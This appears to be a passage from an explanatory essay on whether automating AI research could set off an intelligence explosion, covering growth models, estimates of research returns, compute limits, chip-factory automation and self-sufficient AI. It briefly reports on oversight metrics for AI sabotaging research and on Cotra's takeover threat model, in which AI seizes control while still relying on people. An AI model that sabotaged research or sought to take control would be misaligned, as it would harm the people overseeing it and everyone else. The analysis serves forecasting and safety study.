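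Even if the answer of four is right, it describes a person's output, and a laboratory's progress also depends on how long its experiments run and how many it can afford. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic reports no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The two figures are compatible, because a fourfold speed-up on two thirds of the work, with the remaining third unchanged, gives a total speed-up of 1/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2. If waiting for experiments, reviewing and deciding take up more than a third of the original time and don't get faster, the total stays below two even though everyone's own output has quadrupled. Exaggerated self-estimates could also explain the difference, either alone or in combination with these delays.

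OpenAI's results on real research tasks give no clearer sign of acceleration. The technology writer Ramez Naam reads them as flat in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). His reading doesn't contradict Anthropic's 26%, which measures something different, but it is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's trend holds for the whole field.

Research can speed up even if progress on automation is slow. METR objects that the argument in Anthropic's risk report overlooks how much AI could accelerate research before automating it fully. This speed-up is the most relevant measure for someone worried about the pace of AI progress, but it is only indirect evidence of when the obsolescence regime would begin, because a laboratory can work several times faster, as in the ten-task example, and still depend on its people.

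### Better measurements, and whether they would settle anything

The available data come mostly from benchmarks and from what companies choose to release. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside groups could track regularly. Ten of them relate to how much AI contributes or how fast AI is advancing.

| Measure | What one would record | What it could reveal |
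|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | AI's scores on tasks such as replicating papers and choosing ideas | How much of the work AI might be able to do |
| Comparison of teams | Results of people alone, AI alone and both together on the same tasks | Whether people still add anything, and how much |
| Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed performance | How fast AI is advancing |
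| Staff surveys | AI use and gains in productivity, task by task, as staff report them | Where AI helps most |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in setting agendas, starting large training runs and releasing models | Whether AI has reached the decisions at the top |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from tracking software | Whether people are moving from doing to supervising |
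| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Whether companies need fewer people |
| Use of compute | How a company divides its compute among research activities | Whether more of it goes to running AI internally |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Whether machines are replacing salaries |
| Permissions | What AI may do with and without human approval | How far the company trusts AI to act alone |

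The other four concern oversight. They would show whether AI systems are inclined to sabotage research, how often they have tried, whether a company's controls would catch them, and how many defects slip into the work AI produces.

Comparing teams of AI alone, people alone and both together comes closest to Cotra's removal test. If AI alone beats people alone, that looks like parity, and the gap between AI alone and the mixed team is roughly how much performance would drop if the people were removed. But Chan and colleagues note that such tests leave out ambiguous goals, long projects and coordination between projects, where people probably add most. The result also depends on how skilled the human participants are, and skilled ones are expensive. A company's AI could pass the test on well-defined tasks of a day or so years before the company could do without its staff.

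Compute efficiency is the nearest thing to a direct measure of research progress, but a rise would not show what caused it. A company that doubled its experiments by buying twice as many chips would also make faster progress. Isolating AI's contribution would require an estimate of what the same people and chips would have achieved without AI, and no laboratory runs the experiment that would provide one.

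Some of the figures would be fairly easy to produce, because companies already know their headcount, their spending and roughly where their compute goes. But these are also commercial secrets, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. If publication is voluntary, companies may also leave out weak results.

Even complete data might not end the argument. Toner and colleagues report that participants at the CSET workshop with strong opinions fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to systems far beyond human ability and the other expecting slower progress that levels off short of it. Each group had assumptions that let it explain away contrary evidence. For example, when models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, the group expecting slower progress saw a sign of limited general intelligence,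 while the group expecting rapid progress blamed a shortage of suitable software and expected performance to jump once someone supplied it.

A growing share of automated tasks is equally weak evidence for deciding between fast and slow progress, because it fits both views. People who expect fast progress think each automated task helps to automate the next. People who expect slow progress think AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to define and check, so getting through them quickly only means reaching the hard ones sooner. Redwood Research's findings lend some support to the second view, since the tasks AI does best differ systematically from most AI research. But the findings don't show that the hard tasks will stay hard, and Anthropic's test of next steps, though flawed, suggests that AI is slowly improving at one of them.

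Toner and colleagues arrange the work on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. AI can't fully automate research until it reaches the top, and there may be little evidence from the upper rungs until shortly before then. In the meantime, the time AI takes to move from one rung to the next may help forecast when it will reach the top. The disagreement depends on the upper two rungs, but when Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for either.

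Perhaps the most useful record would track what human researchers do as AI takes over parts of their work, an idea Toner and colleagues mention only briefly. If people keep taking on new kinds of tasks that AI can't do, the expanding pie is the better description, and full automation may be a long way off however high the percentages become. If the list of human tasks only gets shorter, the expanding pie explanation loses support. A laboratory could start keeping such a list now, beginning with Epoch AI's sixty-odd tasks and adding each new job that people invent.

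## When AI research done by AI would speed itself up

Even if AI systems could do every task in AI research, progress would keep accelerating only if the systems improved faster than further improvements became harder to find. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this condition. Cotra's expectation that the rest of the obsolescence regime would soon follow the automation of AI research also depends on it in part.

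Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate how a growing AI workforce could outpace or fall behind the rising difficulty of research in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of AI. In their example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month. After two papers, software is efficient enough to run two such researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months for it. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings can come sooner still. Progress stays steady if each doubling takes exactly twice as much work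 as the last.

### The growth model

Economists have a standard model of innovation that makes this precise. Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed amount of compute, and let *L* be research labour. Then

growth rate of A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve software twice as fast. If λ is below 1, each added researcher contributes less, for example because researchers duplicate work. At λ = 0.5, doubling their number raises the pace by only 41%. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve software half as fast once it has become twice as efficient.

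For software to keep improving at a steady rate, growth in research labour has to offset the growing difficulty. That happens when λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or *r*, is therefore the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

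While people do the research, *L* depends on how many researchers companies hire. Once AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* is above 1.

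Suppose, for example, that β is 1, so that λ equals *r*, and that the first doubling after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 6.0, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 | about 23 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
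| 0.7 | 1.23 | 6.0, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2, 13.8 | about 47 months |

Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient. The total time for the first five differs by a factor of two across the three values of *r*, which an observer might not find dramatic. But the next five would take less than a year at *r* = 1.2, two and a half years at *r* = 1 and about 11 years at *r* = 0.7.

The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but the pace also depends on the gap between λ and β. In a similar example with *r* = 0.7, Forethought leaves out crowding and so uses a λ of 1 and a β of about 1.43. As a result, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% in the table. Progress can still be very fast for a while as it slows. In Forethought's example, the first doubling takes only a month, and software improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

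At *r* = 1.2, the model also has efficiency becoming infinite after about 46 months, which is impossible. The first five doublings take about 23 months and halve the time that a doubling takes, so the infinitely many that remain take only another 23 months in total. A fixed set of chips can only do so much, however good the software, and near that limit *r* would have to fall to zero. Some problems also have to be solved one after another, and each step takes time on real hardware. So *r* would drop below 1 at some point, and growth would follow an S-shaped curve.

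How much progress would come before AI reaches the limit depends on how far that limit lies above the first fully automated researchers. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limit to be close. Humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and AI systems use far more computation in training than a brain probably uses while growing up, which suggests that they could learn much more efficiently. Both points suggest room for improvement, but they give little indication of how hard the improvements would be to find.

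### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software efficiency has improved with how fast research effort has grown.

According to an Epoch AI analysis that Forethought uses, the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Another analysis found that the cost of running a model of a given quality had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settles on a halving time of about six months for both training and running.

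Research effort is harder to measure, so Epoch AI counted the researchers in each field. Its central estimates of *r* vary widely.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much training data it needs) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition, the field in the table most like frontier AI. The estimate for that field ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even image recognition might be below the threshold.

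Forethought then adjusts the figure upward twice. The data leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools, and methods that make models think faster. Including both might double *r*. The data also measure how efficiently AI does old tasks but miss much of its ability to do new ones, and accounting for that might double *r* again. That gives a range of roughly 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because compute was growing throughout the period and would be fixed in the scenario. Forethought's companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), also cites Davidson and Thomas Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

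Only the starting figure is measured. The adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move *r* across the threshold. A range from half the threshold to twice the threshold also gives almost no indication of which side *r* is on.

A newer paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), calculates how fast progress might accelerate. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The calculation uses an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Averaging the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress increases tenfold in about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's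 pace would then take about five weeks.

The result assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. The data are also weak, since only one of the three subfields has a 90% range entirely above 1, and the widest range runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The λ of 1.40 is surprising too, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so researchers help one another more than they hinder one another. With the same *r*, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 44 months if it were 0.5.

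### Why human research may be a poor guide

All these estimates come from a period when companies bought more chips every year, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to the added compute. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains over older designs when training uses a lot of compute and fairly small gains when it uses little. Each increase in scale may also have let researchers look for a new set of easy improvements. If compute were fixed, researchers would stop getting these new sets of improvements, and *r* would be lower than the historical record suggests.

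The measure of efficiency causes a different problem. In the model, doubling efficiency doubles research labour. That makes sense if the gain is in running AI, because the same chips can then run twice as many copies. But the estimates for AI mostly use training efficiency, which gives a company a better model instead of more copies of the old one. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a better model is worth. If many mediocre researchers can't replace one brilliant one, as Chan and colleagues suggest might be true, a better model could be worth a great many extra researchers, and the estimates of *r* would be too low.

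Counting researchers is also crude. Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published papers in a field, but progress in AI may depend on work in neighbouring fields or on engineers who publish nothing. The count could therefore overstate or understate growth in the number of contributors, depending on whether the group left out grew more slowly or faster than the group counted.

Full automation would also take the model far outside the conditions in which economists have tested it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task with an eight-hour limit. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million, while frontier companies employ thousands. This assumes that AI as good as a human expert would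 cost no more to run than today's models, but the first such AI might be much more expensive. Forethought notes that if it had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people.

Millions of extra researchers may not speed up progress in proportion to their number. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual forecasting argument that if algorithm quality has grown faster than research inputs, AI researchers should set off an explosion. But the historical data come from workforces that grew gradually. Twenty million researchers might soon run out of work they could usefully do in parallel, and λ would fall.

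Some of the most direct evidence on AI labour comes from a small experiment by METR, described in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' time cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed gained. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but had almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results came from a single run, and later models may do better. Redwood Research's agents ran into much the same limit on their heavily optimised problem.

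### The compute objection

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. By one Epoch AI estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model, and the rest for final training runs. If automation multiplied the researchers but not the chips, each researcher would have far less compute, and the extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for it.

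How much they could still add depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If labour and compute start out equally important, economists often write research output as

research output = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *E* is compute for experiments and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). (At an elasticity of exactly 1, output is the square root of *L* times *E*.) Suppose, as an illustration, that research labour grows a thousandfold while *E* stays fixed.

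| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 1,000 times the labour | Most that extra labour could ever achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 266 times | No limit |

With any elasticity below 1, fixed compute caps research output. In the growth model, λ would fall towards zero as the AI workforce grew, and *r* would fall with it.

In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative price of research labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow as the best models grow.

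If useful experiments don't have to grow along with the largest training runs, better software makes up for much of the shortage of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so experiments keep up with researchers. But if a useful experiment has to be, say, a hundredth of the size of the largest training run, efficiency doesn't help, because the company uses the gain to make its largest run more powerful. The experiments then have to grow in step, and the chips can run only as many as before. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion in this case. Nobody has established which case is closer to the truth.

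Forethought replies that AI researchers might get around a shortage of compute in several ways. They might learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers might also waste less compute by catching bugs before an experiment starts and stopping it as soon as the result is clear. They might move to work that needs little compute, such as better prompting, or even find an approach to AI that hardly relies on experiments.

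These replies are plausible, but none is backed by measurements. Choosing experiments well also takes research taste, which AI has been slow to acquire. Forethought accepts that even successful workarounds could slow progress and reduce *r* substantially.

Another finding also suggests that software progress may depend on compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that pattern held on fixed compute, automated researchers might invent excellent algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use. But the pattern may result from how the industry grew, since companies that expected more chips every year had little reason to look for methods that work well at small scale. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a strong incentive to look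 for such methods.

Training takes time as well as chips. A frontier training run can last three months or more, and a new model can't help with research until its training is finished. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an acceleration but not prevent it. But each run has to be shorter than the last for progress to keep accelerating, and Chan and colleagues think it unclear how much known methods can shorten them.

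### Adding better chips and more factories

Few people expect compute to stay fixed, but assuming it does isolates what software could do alone. AI could also help design chips and eventually make them. Forethought separates three feedback loops and gives a rough probability that each would sustain acceleration once AI had automated the work involved.

| Loop | What AI improves | Estimate of *r* | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
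|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and data | About 1 | About 50% | |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the ways to make them | About 4 | About 65% | About 75% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building the factories | Well above 1 | About 80% | About 90% |

For chip technology, Forethought starts from a historical *r* of about 5, counting all spending on research. It reduces this to 3 because human thought makes up perhaps 60% of that spending. It then doubles the 3 to 6, because better chips let a company train a better model as well as run more copies. Finally, it lowers the estimate to about 4 because the easy gains run out. The probability is modest for such a high estimate, partly because experts think chips are approaching the fundamental limits of the current technology.

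80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that from 1971 to 2011, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold, or about 20 doublings. As a rough estimate, computing power therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of investment.

For chip production, *r* should be about 1 from scale alone, because twice as many robots and factories should be able to build about twice as many new ones. Any improvement to the robots then takes *r* above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower it, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

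Forethought calls these probabilities very rough and leaves out regulation and other human obstacles. Its probabilities for combined loops show that it expects the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent. If the loops were independent, the chance that software or chip technology could sustain acceleration alone would be 82.5%, higher than the 75% in the table. One reason they might fail together is that all three would be weaker if greater intelligence were of little use in research.

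The loops also run at very different speeds, because a company can deploy better software almost at once, but a new chip factory takes years to build. 80,000 Hours thinks the evidence is stronger for the hardware loop than for the software loop, and links this to a disagreement among forecasters. Those who emphasise software tend to expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, while those who emphasise chips and robots expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

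*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general model of feedback loops that reinforce one another. In the model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together overcome diminishing returns.

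Software and chips can accelerate together even if neither would alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1% better software makes further software improvements arrive 0.8% faster, and 1% better chips make further chip improvements arrive 0.7% faster. Both figures are below 1, so progress in either sector would slow down without help from the other. Now suppose 1% better software also makes chip improvements arrive 0.3% faster, and 1% better chips do the same for software. Software falls short of the threshold of 1 by 0.2 and chips by 0.3. Progress accelerates in both sectors because the product of the cross-effects, 0.09, is larger than the product of the shortfalls, 0.06.

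In a simple simulation matched to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and assume only 5% automation in other sectors. Growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough. That condition presupposes an answer to much of the dispute, since the sceptics' main point is that the last tasks may take a long time to automate. The simulation does show that the software loop need not be strong enough to produce this growth alone, provided that AI also contributes somewhat to research elsewhere.

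### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

Estimates of *r* describe what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues examine the feedback that exists already, while people still do much of the work. In September 2026 they proposed a test of whether progress in AI has become a "self-sustaining acceleration". This means that AI alone would be enough to keep speeding progress up, even if human labour, training compute and every other outside input stopped growing. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

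returns to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from more efficient software > 1

Each number gives the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The first, the returns to research, is about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their figure implies that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Nobody has measured the second number well, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for AI research to speed itself up. Those 4.5 points would have to roughly double effective research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

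They then estimate how much each point has sped up work in practice. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, staff estimated their gain at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about half. The feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, because that would require research effort to double too.

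The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated, and labour is only one input to research effort. The survey was also about a different model, Mythos Preview. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain per point would have been about 19%, above the threshold.

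The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it using a threefold yearly improvement in software efficiency, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. Using the tenfold figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to between 7% and 8%, and the 9% would then exceed it. But the other numbers have probably changed too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster, the returns to research are lower than the tenfold figure alone would suggest. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for determining whether AI research has passed the threshold.

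*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) helps explain why better AI can speed up research only slightly while people still do part of the work. In its model, as under Amdahl's law, the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Making machines slightly better speeds up research in proportion to their share of research spending. If machines account for 40% of the budget, making them 10% better speeds up progress by about 4%. That share falls as machines improve, because more of the money goes to the people who do the remaining tasks, but it rises when machines take over more tasks. So the feedback from better AI to faster research could stay weak for years while AI improves impressively at what it already does well, then strengthen quickly as the last human tasks disappear.

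Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent support. Agreement among these papers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small and several papers share authors. Eth and Davidson, whose estimates of *r* appear above, are among the 22 authors, and Basil Halperin worked on both the innovation-network model and the threshold calculation.

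A shortage of data could also hold AI back. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In AI research, agents can get around this by making a change, testing it and learning from the result. That may not work in biology and other fields that depend on slower or more expensive results from the real world.

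Both groups ask companies for much the same information, above all how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. This would address the compute objection directly but would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both.

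An acceleration could also begin and then stop. By Amdahl's law, if training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute needed can't fall by more than half. Some improvements also have natural limits. Code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly exhausts the kinds of improvement it is good at, and progress then slows until it learns to make the others.

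They also think that, in the near term, narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate than broad ones. AI might become vastly better at optimising algorithms, writing software and proving theorems, where results are easy to check, while improving much more slowly at work that needs data from outside the computer. AI research could then speed itself up for some time while most of the economy still needed people. But a narrow system might also discover how to learn new skills from very few examples, which would help it with almost everything else.

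## What it would take for AI to make its own chips, power and robots

An AI system that could do all of AI research would still run on chips that people make and electricity that people supply. So the obsolescence regime also requires automating AI production, which is mostly physical work.

### From quartz mines to power plants

According to Globaïa's *AI Backbone* (2026), a visual map of the industry, a handful of countries supply most of the quartz, gallium and rare earths that chip factories need. At the mines, people operate and repair heavy machinery and deal with unpredictable geology. A few suppliers refine the minerals into ultra-pure silicon, specialty gases and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits. Other companies make the blank wafers and the masks that carry the circuit patterns.

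Chip design is the part of the chain most like AI research, because engineers do it on computers. Nvidia, Google and a few others design AI chips, but most designers send their blueprints to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI points out that chip production grows only as fast as its slowest link. Automation is limited in the same way, because a chip factory that ran without people would still shut down soon after people stopped making its wafers and gases.

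Machines already do much of the work in chip factories, or fabs. At TSMC, according to Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025), robots hanging from tracks carry the wafers so that human hands don't spoil the polished surfaces. People are needed mainly to maintain the equipment. Shim's *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* summarises an April 2026 study of this work by SEMI, the industry's trade association. It reports that preventive maintenance, which means inspecting, replacing and calibrating parts before they fail, still relies heavily on manual labour. More than 97% of component logistics is unsuited to robotic handling, so people do the last stretch by hand.

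SEMI also found that, on average, more than eight years pass between the industry recognizing what autonomous fabs need and deploying it. It blames incompatible equipment, data formats and packaging rather than the technology. SEMI writes the industry's standards, so it has some interest in calling for more of them. But its diagnosis is plausible, because a robot can't replace a part that only a human arm can reach.

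Fab managers spend 40% to 70% of their time on unexpected failures, according to SEMI, and an unplanned stop can cost up to $1 million an hour.

Dextro, a robot from the equipment maker Lam Research, already performs certain maintenance tasks at several fabs, according to Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset*. The Korean memory maker SK hynix wants robots to supply parts and handle chemicals as well as maintain equipment, according to 김 (2026), *SK하이닉스, 2030년 '자율형 팹' 구축 선언…'생산·제조 혁신' 추진*. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* describes these areas as "still highly dependent on humans".

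SK hynix aims to have an autonomous fab by 2030, and Samsung wants unmanned fabs by the same year. Dong-Ilbo's *‘AI 공장장’이 반도체 설계-제조 총괄… 숙련공 노하우도 익힌다* (2026) reports that SK hynix plans to open its first fab meant to run without human intervention in 2027. In the company's existing fabs, AI does little more than optimise the process. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) describes a video Samsung showed in March 2026, in which a mobile robot brings parts to a humanoid robot that inspects a faulty machine. But Chen's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (2026) reports that in November the two companies and their American rival Micron were still working on a common standard for charging the mobile robots in their fabs.

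An "unmanned" fab might also depend on many people outside it. Samsung has begun sharing live production data with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers. According to Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, suppliers can now diagnose remotely some faults that once required a technician's visit. This reduces visits to the fab, but the suppliers still need technicians.

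Finished chips go into data centres, where people install servers and replace the ones that break. Other people build and repair the power plants and mend power lines after storms. Nobody seems to have surveyed mines or power plants the way SEMI surveyed fabs. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and record what people and robots each do at every step.

### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

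The end point of this automation is self-sufficient AI. Cotra counts the chips, factories, power supply and robots as part of it, and requires that the AI population could, without people, keep making more copies of itself until it came close to hard physical limits.

The AI systems would first have to keep themselves running by constantly repairing and eventually replacing their power plants, buildings and chips. They would also have to multiply. At first they could do this with better software, for example by training smaller models that do the same work, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Those gains would run out, and further growth would require new mines, wafers, lithography machines (which print the circuits), data centres and power stations.

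Over a long enough period, AI systems would also need new science. Growth over many orders of magnitude would exhaust some materials and power sources, so the systems would have to find others. They might have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks the hardware would end up unrecognisable.

The definition of self-sufficiency doesn't require efficiency. An AI population that grew very slowly and did half its jobs badly would qualify as long as it kept growing. Self-sufficiency is therefore close to adequacy in AI production, and people could still be very useful to AI systems that didn't strictly need them.

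Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had proposed a similar definition of AGI that required only the capability for self-sufficiency. Cotra also requires deployment. She expects it to follow capability quickly, partly because earlier AI will already have automated much of the production chain, so newer models can take over from older ones. Forecasting self-sufficiency reveals an important disagreement with anyone who expects a long delay.

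She is professionally interested in whether AI systems could take over the world, and deployment matters to that question too. AI systems that killed everyone before they could support themselves would not survive, however capable they were in theory. She adds that they might be able to take control while still relying on people for physical work, so the milestone can't be used to decide when precautions become necessary.

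### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not will within ten. In an Asterisk debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology at Understanding AI, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's view comes largely from writing about robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. He wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repairs, human upkeep and thin margins. Waymo's driverless taxis also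 work, but he expects the company to need years more to replace most taxi drivers.

These cases are a good reason not to treat a successful demonstration as the end of the work. They are weaker evidence of how fast companies would move if the robots made something scarcer than meals.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about why today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra leans towards blaming poor control, which she thinks was also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots more useful, and today's factories would already be producing the bodies that AI needs. Lee can imagine AI having the necessary intelligence within ten years, but he doubts that it would have enough bodies, or good enough ones. One test would be to have a skilled person try to do a technician's job by controlling a robot remotely. If the person can do a task this way,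 the robot's body is adequate for that task and its software is the problem.

Hands are the hardest part of the body to match. Lee notes that dancing is fairly easy for robots, because it is largely a matter of physics, but that they struggle to pick something up without crushing it. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. As she recalls it, Brooks argues that we don't have sensors that could record the signals a robot would need to learn from. She also gave the usual reply, that other sensors might make up for poor touch, as radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) make up for the limits of cameras in cars.

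Lee later weakened his own argument by conceding that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, though people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. SEMI's first priority for automated maintenance is likewise equipment that robots can work on. Good hands may therefore matter less in new fabs than in old ones, or in places where nobody will redesign the machines.

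Durability is a separate problem. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs within days. He accepts that once manufacturers scale up a product that works, its cost falls fairly predictably. But a robot that goes back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out isn't economical. Robots could repair one another, but if every hour of work caused more than an hour of repairs, a robot workforce could not maintain itself.

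### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of it is not in any book.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge before anyone disappears, because automating those jobs is profitable. She adds that by then AI may be so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

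SK Group, which owns SK hynix, is already attempting the first of these because its experienced workers are retiring. Dong-A Ilbo describes a system that records what these workers decide, along with the sensor readings and alarms at the time. Veterans sometimes stop production and sometimes just keep watching in situations that look the same, and the system is supposed to learn the difference. SK has applied it in its energy, chemical, shipbuilding and battery businesses, where it was still under validation in early 2026.

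This makes Lee's thought experiment less worrying for faults that recur, since each recurrence adds to the record. For a fault that has never happened before, everything depends on Cotra's second answer, which no fab has tested.

### The last 1% and the money in it

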